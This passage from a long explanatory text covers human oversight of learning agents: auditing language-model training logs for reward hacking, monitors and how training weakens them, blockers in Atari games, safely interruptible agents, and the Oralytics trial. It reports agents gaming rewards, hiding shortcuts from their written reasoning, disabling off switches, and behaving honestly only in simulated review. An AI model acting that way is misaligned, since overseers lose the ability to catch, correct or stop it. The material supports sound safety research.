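A reviewer can only judge what the simulator shows. If the simulator has no data on what lies beyond the ramp, it may show the robot driving across a smooth floor, and the reviewer will approve. A clear but false picture does not alert the reviewer to a problem the way a blurred or incoherent one would.

Errors also build up with each simulated step. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step clip has about a 61% chance of being correct throughout, and a 100-step plan about 37%. To limit this, Rahtz and colleagues trained their simulator to predict many steps ahead. They found that its accuracy declined gradually with less training data, so engineers may be able to estimate how much more data they need.

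Searching for the highest predicted reward makes the problem worse, since it can find trajectories that look good only because of a simulator error. Chen, Shi and colleagues similarly saw policies learn to exploit errors in a model of the environment. A larger λ counteracts this by favouring likely trajectories, but it also hides the unusual behaviour that a reviewer most needs to see.

Some dangers have no warning signs in any simulator. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is almost no intermediate state between safe and broken for a reviewer to mark as risky. They also warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

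ReQueST also does not have people review or approve the agent's actual plans before it follows them. In the 3D tests, the agent simulated 128 random plans of 100 steps each, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 steps and planned again. The reviewers had shaped the reward model that ranked the plans, but they did not check the plan it ranked highest.

### Auditing the training logs of language models

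Language models usually have no exploration values to map, and a simulator cannot easily reproduce every website or program they might use, so supervisors depend heavily on training logs. When a model works as an agent, using tools to complete long tasks, a complete log must include more than the model's text. For example, *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an agent called ROME, describes one program that trains the model, another that runs the isolated environments (sandboxes) in which it acts, and a third that manages the model's input. If engineers keep only the text, they can miss changes the model made to files or services.

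*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes the training of Occamy-1.0, a model for office tasks. During a long task, the software around the model may shorten or rewrite the history the model sees, but the model's changes to files remain. The team therefore stores the model's exact input and output, along with the effects on the environment and the final grade, and sets aside any run where these records do not match.

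Logs can also show exploration that the reward does not reflect. In one of the team's runs, the reward stayed flat for a long time while the model's use of parallel tool calls varied widely. The reward began to rise only after this behaviour settled. The team now tracks tool use, the number of turns and trajectory length alongside the reward, and inspects any change in behaviour that the reward does not explain.

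The team audited Occamy-1.0's logs for reward hacking in three stages. Automatic detectors first searched for signs such as a high reward for very little work. The second stage was a review of each trajectory in the context of its task, with an independent second review of every suspicious case. The last stage compared serious cases with the raw record of tool calls. The team confirmed a hack only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and it left cases with missing evidence open for a person to examine. It confirmed four of the 4,352 trajectories as hacks, and all four came from repeated runs of the same task.

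The team blames flaws in its tasks and grading rather than deliberate deception by the model. Some tasks asked for things that the available tools couldn't do, so the model could earn reward by inventing something plausible. Selecting training tasks by success rate made this worse, because an impossible task that the model "solved" by cheating looked like a useful one.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes audits on a larger scale. At each training step, Xiaomi's models produced 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 trajectories. Before training, Xiaomi's engineers had another agent search the environments for ways to cheat. They fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found nothing more. They also had an auditing agent read four attempts at each coding task and decide which were correct. If its verdict differed from the reward, they checked the task for faulty tests.

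Xiaomi's engineers expected the models to find new shortcuts during training, so they kept auditing the logs offline and fixed the environments based on what they found. A separate automatic grader set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero. If 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests and one of those four copied a published solution, the copied answer initially gets a reward of 1, which is 0.75 above the group's average of 0.25. After the correction, its reward is 0 and the average is 0.19, so the copied answer is 0.19 below average and training makes such answers less likely.

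Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training for both of Xiaomi's models, though 2% of a single step would be about 500 trajectories. The figure excludes any hacks that the grader failed to recognise. It cannot be compared directly with Occamy-1.0's 0.09%, because the tasks, models and standards for confirming a hack were all different.

### How many trajectories to read

Occamy-1.0's rate shows how easily a small sample can miss a rare problem. If a fraction p of the trajectories in a large log are hacks, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

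1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a hack rate of p = 4/4,352, a sample of 100 includes a hack only about 9% of the time. A supervisor who wants a 95% chance of finding one has to read about 3,260. At ten minutes each, that takes 543 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work. If the supervisor recognises only half of the hacks they see, the number they have to read doubles to about 6,500.

Finding no hacks in a small random sample is weak evidence that hacks are rare. Someone who reads 100 random trajectories and finds none can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all trajectories contain hacks.

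These figures hold if the reviewer picks individual trajectories at random from the whole log. But reviewers often work task by task, since they have to understand a task before they can judge an attempt at it. For them, even these figures are too optimistic, because all four hacks came from one task. If the 4,352 trajectories came from 272 tasks with 16 attempts each, a reviewer who reads every attempt at six random tasks reads 96 trajectories but has only a 2% chance of picking the task with the hacks. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read every attempt at 259 of the 272 tasks.

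The hack rate is also uncertain because hacks cluster on the same tasks. A supervisor who sees four hacks of one faulty task has found only one fault, and the next set of tasks might contain none or several. Training could make a rare hack common within a few updates, so a rate measured early may soon be out of date.

Reading one attempt at each of the 272 tasks would find a hack 25% of the time, only slightly better than reading 272 random trajectories. Reviewers can work more efficiently by using the Accio Team's detectors to choose the most suspicious trajectories to read first. But this finds only the kinds of hack the detectors can pick out, so reviewers still need to read a random sample to look for others.

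### Finding when a hack began

Once reviewers find a hack, engineers need to know when it started so that they can return to a version of the model from before then. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created training runs in which they could measure when hacking began. A language model scored answers against written criteria, and the researchers added a hidden bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Because they recorded the score with and without the bonus, they could see when the model being trained began to pursue the bonus instead of quality.

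A 4-billion-parameter model trained in eight settings learned to exploit the bonus in six. The hacks began between steps 68 and 478. Within each of the two datasets, hacks began earlier when the rewarded feature had tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. Ordinary training then made the feature more common, which gave the model more chances to discover the bonus. With only three hacked runs per dataset, this pattern is suggestive at best.

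The researchers then tested whether automatic detectors could find the starting point from the log alone. The detectors had access to the prompts, answers, scores and grading criteria, but not the hidden bonus. The table shows the total distance between their estimates and the true starting points across the runs in which they found a hack.

| Detector | Total error in steps | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|
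| Specialised agent, better of two models | 120 | 0 of 6 |
| Specialised agent, other model | 167 | 0 of 6 |
| General coding agent, four models | 198 to 420 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 217 | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 300 | 3 of 6 |

The fixed monitors judged each training step separately. A single answer that praises itself may look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when self-praise is common in late answers but absent from early ones. The specialised agent compared early and late steps, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began.

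Estimating a hack's start too early causes a different problem from estimating it too late. One general agent put the start of a hack at step 121, when it began around step 301. An engineer who relied on this estimate would throw away about 180 steps of sound training. Another agent put the start at step 220 for a hack that began at step 116, so the engineer would restore a model that had already learned the hack. Wang and colleagues used one small model and one bias at a time, and every run in the comparison contained a hack, so they did not measure the rate of false alarms there.

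### The limits of reviewers and monitors

People can read only a small part of a large training log. A typical trajectory in MiMo-V2.6's training is over 100,000 tokens long, and at ten minutes per trajectory, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to review a single training step. Simpler material can also be slow to review. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors took 10 hours to make 700 judgements, nearly a minute each, on clips that showed less than a second of movement.

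Automated judges can check every trajectory, but this takes computation. Grading took 12.7% of the computation in the larger MiMo-V2.6 model's reinforcement learning, which cost $2.6 million. Judges also make mistakes, and when hacks are rare, most of the trajectories they flag may be honest. Suppose a judge flags 90% of hacks and 1% of honest trajectories. In a log of 100,000 trajectories with Occamy-1.0's rate of hacking, it would flag about 83 hacks and about 1,000 honest trajectories. Only about one in 13 flagged trajectories would be a hack, so someone still has to check them before acting on them.

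Many judges rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In several of the MiMo-V2.6 cases, the model wrote that it would look for an existing fix, which made the shortcut easy to recognise. But a model may solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, or may leave the shortcut out of what it writes. The judge then has to rely on the model's actions and answers alone.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that using a monitor's alarms to penalise answers during training can weaken the monitor, because training then favours whatever it fails to flag. Monitors not used in training can also become less accurate, so keeping one in reserve gives only partial protection. A monitor's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well it would work during training.

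Several design choices reduced hacking in these tests on a 4-billion-parameter model. More capable language models made better judges. Setting monitors to flag more cases helped, even though it caused more false alarms. For monitors that read the model's internal activity instead of its answers, dropping flagged answers from training generally worked better than penalising them. Easier problems also helped, because the model could get more of its reward from legitimate solutions. Without any monitor, all the coding runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of those on easy problems.

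Wong and colleagues combined these choices in two other tasks. In the first, the model answered medical questions, and hacking meant agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge reduced this by about 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the second, the model wrote biographies and could hack by inventing facts to add detail. The improved judge reduced this by 86 points, while a monitor of internal activity reduced it by only 9. The researchers still concluded that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the training tasks.

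## Human permission, interruption and review during exploration

An exploration weight affects every action. If people want a robot to explore a corridor but stay off a ramp, they need a control that applies to particular actions. They can block an action as the agent attempts it, have the agent ask for permission, build limits into the equipment around it, or review each batch of data it collects before letting it collect the next.

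### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person supervised an agent as it learned to play Atari games. At each step, the person saw the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty in place of its usual reward. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over from the person for the rest of training.

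The researchers chose a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. Changing the agent's action at the last moment could prevent any of these, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game. Two of the researchers oversaw the first four and a half hours of training, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. The blocker then oversaw another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

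Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, deaths fell from about one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

An earlier version of the *Road Runner* blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a way to die that the blocker missed. Dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the second, so the agent gained from any death that wasn't blocked. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. This part of the screen looks different from the rest, which is presumably why the blocker missed these deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in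 the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An exploring agent in effect searches for the blocker's errors, and it will keep using any error that increases its reward.

Penalties without blocking did not work either. Agents that only received a large negative reward for each catastrophe never stopped causing them. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered *Pong* and measured how many catastrophes it attempted per episode:

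| | Agent samples its actions | Agent always takes its most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning off | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing the random choice of actions did not help while the agent was still learning. The researchers conclude that the network kept forgetting how bad the catastrophes were. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A supervisor who switches off random exploration therefore still needs the blocker throughout training.

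The main obstacle to using this method more widely is the human time it takes. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For *Pong* this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The total is low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once it has learned to avoid them, it attempts one about every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching, or well over a year of full-time work. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them all.

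Labelling takes less human time if the agent explores aggressively early on, because it tries more catastrophic actions while someone is there to block them. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that the person could take breaks while the agent stays in familiar states, but this requires a detector that never misses a new danger.

In robotics, people often take over the controls during training, and the robot learns from their corrections. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that most systems of this kind still need an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It describes a system that gives these jobs to a second learning agent, with human takeover as a fallback. Because the second agent learns at the same time as the robot, human takeover may be most needed at the start of training.

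### How interruptions affect learning

Stopping an agent can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. In a simplified version, sorting earns 0.6 and fetching earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. So fetching earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

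Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. This depends on the learning rule, as one of their examples shows. An agent moves between two rooms, with a discount factor γ of 0.5. In the first room, it can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by going to the second room. There it can earn another 1 with a good action, but half the time a person interrupts and forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, the best plan earns 1 at every step and is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, while staying in the first room is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

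Suppose the agent starts with accurate values for the task without interruptions. In the second room, the good action is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so it updates the value of going there towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, so after an interruption its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the average over interrupted and uninterrupted visits is 1.75. This is less than the 1.8 for staying in the first room, so the Sarsa agent learns to stay there, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

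Their proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If people always interrupted it in some state, it could never try the other actions there. The proof therefore lets an interruption take effect only with probability θ, which rises towards 1. On the agent's nth visit to a state, designers can set

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where ε is the probability of a random move, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent makes a random move and escapes interruption is then at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying each action, although it does so more and more rarely.

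Under this condition the stop button sometimes fails, because θ is the probability that the agent obeys after someone has pressed it. With both constants at 1, the button fails 10% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 1% of the time on the ten-thousandth. That failure rate would be unacceptable near a ledge. An engineer can make the button work every time there, but then the agent may never learn the best action at the edge. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a robot that breaks when it falls.

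Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, like Sarsa, does not determine how an agent responds to interruptions. They tested four algorithms in two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves are then random.

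| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | The next action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of whole runs | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa makes essentially the same correction as Orseau and Armstrong's version. It is on-policy but ignores interruptions, as Q-learning does. The agents that leave the off switch alone also fail to protect themselves from the whisky, because they ignore every difference between the action they chose and the action that happened. To get the right behaviour in both grids, designers must decide, for each kind of interference, whether the agent should treat it as part of its environment.

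In another test, the agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in its reward. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real run if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced agents that tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor caught them every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these agents are preferable even though they earn less reward, because they make the flaw obvious. People who review behaviour in a simulator should know which learning algorithm produced it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible.

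### Exploration that skips a request for permission

People can also train an agent to ask for help at risky moments, so that nobody has to watch every step, as Overman and Bayati (2025) did in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, a pretrained system proposes an action, and the agent chooses either to "play", which carries the action out, or to "ask". At the same time, an overseer chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The overseer can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent has asked. Overman and Bayati ruled out forced intervention to study situations where it would be impractical or impossible.

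The agent and the overseer share one reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In a grid with lava, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight removes the danger completely, it increases the expected reward whenever the risk of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. Over training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent and overseer settled on asking and overseeing at about 28% of steps.

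A more realistic experiment used 144 office and household tasks whose instructions left out something important, such as which guests should get access to a smart lock. One language model played the agent and another played the overseer, each with 30 billion parameters, so no person took part. On the 30 tasks held back for testing, the trained agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

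These figures describe the models without exploration, but during training they chose at random 10% of the time. The average reward reached 8.4 in tests but only 3.5 in training, and Overman and Bayati attribute the gap to random actions that occasionally triggered large penalties. The agent has only two choices, so choosing at random at a risky step can mean acting without permission. If both choices are equally likely, an agent that has learned always to ask will still fail to ask 5% of the time. If the overseer explores in the same way, then at about 10% of risky steps the agent will fail to ask, the overseer will fail to oversee, or both. In a task with three such steps, this happens at least once in about 27% of runs.

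A supervisor who read only the test results would misjudge how safe the agent is while it learns. Engineers can stop random exploration from changing whether the agent asks permission, but only after the agent has learned when to ask, since it learns this by trying both asking and not asking. Until then, the agent should train where a skipped request does no harm, or other software should hold risky actions until someone approves them.

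Overman and Bayati also prove that, with a shared reward, an agent that gains by asking less cannot make the human worse off by doing so. This guarantee does not cover exploration, because a random move may not benefit the agent. It also depends on people having listed the unsafe actions correctly in the reward.

### Limits outside the learner

A limit enforced by software or hardware outside the agent also applies to the agent's random moves. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the software around a model its harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, manages its passwords, and can cap its spending or hold an action for approval. They suggest that a laboratory system that can run only approved procedures behind interlocks (devices that prevent unsafe operation) may be more trustworthy than an agent whose work seems less serious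 but who has unrestricted access to networks and accounts.

For a delivery robot, such a limit could be a locked gate at the ramp, or a program that removes the ramp from the available actions. Suppose the robot's policy gives the near desk a probability of 0.5, the corridor 0.3 and the ramp 0.2. The program sets the ramp's probability to zero and rescales the others to about 0.63 and 0.38. The ramp's probability stays at zero even if someone raises κ or policy churn changes the policy's output, and the robot can still explore the corridor.

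The learning rule has to account for a permanent limit. If Q-learning still includes the ramp when it looks for the best next action, it can give the area around the gate a high value that the robot can never collect, and the robot will keep driving up to the gate. Exploration values cause a similar problem, because the robot never gets onto the ramp and so the ramp stays unfamiliar and attractive. Engineers can prevent both problems by removing the ramp from the updates as well as from the choice of action. But they should keep temporary interruptions, such as carrying the robot in from the rain, out of what the robot learns.

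Fixed limits cover only the dangers that people have foreseen. Saunders and colleagues turned to human labels because hand-written rules do not scale to complex settings with many kinds of accident. A limit also has to match the way the agent acts. Zhu and Cai explain that a service can check and record a structured request, such as a payment with a named recipient and amount, more easily than the same payment made by clicking through a website. They also warn that having a takeover button available does not prove that human control is effective.

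### Reviewing exploration in batches

Agents can often learn well with very few pauses for review. In a batched bandit problem, a program divides its trials into batches and follows a plan fixed at the start of each one. It uses the results only between batches, when people can also review the results and change which actions it may try.

The timing of the reviews matters a great deal. Suppose a program has T = 1,000,000 plays on two slot machines whose average payouts differ by less than 1. Leaving out logarithms, a machine still in use after t plays is probably worse than the best by at most about 1/√t, as in the earlier slot-machine example. A batch that runs from play t to play t′ then loses at most about t′/√t. To keep this loss at √T, the next review should come at

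t′ = √(T × t)

If the first review comes after √T plays, the reviews fall at about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 plays, and the last batch runs to the end. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) also spreads the loss evenly across batches, in a harder problem where the best option depends on the situation. Four reviews at equal intervals would be much worse, because the first would come after 200,000 plays. By then, a program that alternates between the machines would have played the worse one 100,000 times, compared with 500 times if the first review came at 1,000 plays.

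*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) proves a lower bound on the loss. With K options, M batches and review points fixed in advance, the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least

c √K T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

where c is a constant. The table shows the last factor for a million trials.

| Batches | Reviews | Power of T | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
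| 3 | 2 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 4 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| Unlimited | After every trial | 1/2 | 1,000 |

With a single review, regret over T trials grows as T^(2/3), as it does when an algorithm explores for a fixed time and then commits to one option. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) shows that dividing the trials into about log₂ log T batches, with reviews between them, is enough for regret of order √T. For a million trials, that is roughly four batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* shows that choosing the review dates in response to results brings essentially no further gain, so an organisation can schedule its reviewers in advance.

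More reviews help when one option is clearly better and the program could identify it quickly. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret in such cases is up to about T^(1/B) times the optimum without batching, where T is the number of trials and B is the number of batches. For a million trials, this factor is about 16 with five batches and 2.7 with 14.

These theorems assume that each option's average reward stays fixed and that one trial does not affect the next. A robot moving through a building violates the second assumption, because each move changes what it can do next. The schedule also requires knowing the number of trials beforehand. The results describe how regret grows but leave out constants, so they do not prove that these four review points are the best possible for a million trials. If one trial can injure someone, a first review after 1,000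 trials is too late, and people need to be able to block actions or set hard limits within each batch.

### The Oralytics trial

A dental-health trial combined most of these controls. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Between September 2023 and July 2024, the trial enrolled 79 participants for 70 days each and gave them toothbrushes with sensors. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt. It updated its model every Sunday with data from all participants, so its policy stayed the same for a week at a time.

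The algorithm had little room to explore. Participants reported when they usually brushed, and these times determined when a prompt could arrive. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) explains that the times stayed fixed throughout the trial and that the system randomised only whether to send a prompt. The system therefore could not try sending prompts at other times, such as the middle of the night.

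The designers also limited how certain the algorithm could become. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give the function that turns the estimated benefit of a prompt, x, into a probability of sending it:

ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / (1 + c·exp(−bx))ᵏ

The constants b, c and k set the shape of the curve. The algorithm averages ρ over its uncertainty about x, so the probability stays between L_min and L_max, which are above 0 and below 1. If the limits were 0.2 and 0.8, a participant for whom prompts seemed useless would still get about 28 of them over 140 decision times.

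The lower limit forces the algorithm to keep exploring, so researchers can compare prompts with no prompts after the trial. This is reasonable when the worst result is an unwanted reminder. For a treatment with side effects, a minimum probability could be dangerous. The monitoring paper notes that such trials restrict the available actions according to the participant's condition.

Staff checked every day how many prompts each participant had received and contacted the engineers if the number was too high or too low. Automatic checks sent an immediate email about serious problems, such as an unreasonable number of prompts or a failure to save data. By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no problems in the most serious category. But elsewhere in the system, the program that collected the prompt schedules had stopped waiting too soon and sent blank schedules to some phones. Clinical staff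 noticed on their dashboard that only a few participants had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

The designers had also decided in advance what would happen when something broke:

| Problem | Fallback |
|---|---|
| The phone does not receive a new schedule | It follows the last one, which covers the rest of the trial |
| The system cannot build a schedule | It sends each prompt with a probability of 0.5 |
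| New data are missing or malformed | The system stores what it has but does not learn from it |

The trial needed all three fallbacks. The algorithm's servers went down for two days in November, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January, affecting 24. During these outages, the phones relied on their old schedules. The second fallback replaces the learned policy with random choices, so a breakdown increases exploration. This is harmless for toothbrushing prompts, but a delivery robot that loses its policy should stop.

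The results also show how easily a reviewer can mistake chance for learning. For participants who had brushed poorly, had received several prompts and had not opened the app the day before, the estimated benefit of a morning prompt rose during the trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with no real benefit in that situation, and similar patterns appeared by chance. In two other situations they highlighted, the same test indicated that the algorithm had learned something. Someone reviewing an agent between batches could use this kind of comparison before letting it act on an apparent trend.

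Staff had little freedom to change the algorithm during the trial. The trial's designers wanted other scientists to be able to replicate it, and improvised changes make that difficult. Most human control therefore came through rules set before the first participant joined.

### Consent and legal requirements

Participants in Oralytics had joined a registered trial, and an ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles had approved the consent procedures. But users of a website or navigation app may not know that an algorithm is experimenting on them. Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised this problem in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), a paper on the ethics of systems that run experiments automatically. They considered it urgent because such systems could affect services that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare.

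Consent is harder to obtain when an agent explores, because it chooses new experiments as it learns, so nobody can describe each one beforehand. An ethics board can still approve the list of actions the agent may try, the limits on their probabilities and the conditions for stopping. The consent of the agent's owner or user does not cover other people affected by its experiments, such as the patients in a hospital that lets a robot explore its corridors. Zhu and Cai argue that affected people need their own ways to receive notice, object and obtain a remedy.

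The European Union's AI Act sets rules for stopping systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and medical devices, and for how they keep learning. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can, as appropriate, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. If the system keeps learning after it reaches the market, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs.

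Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the amended text for their date.

Neither article mentions exploration or specifies what a system should learn from being stopped. An agent that learns the way Sarsa does could halt safely every time someone presses the button and still learn to avoid the places where people press it.
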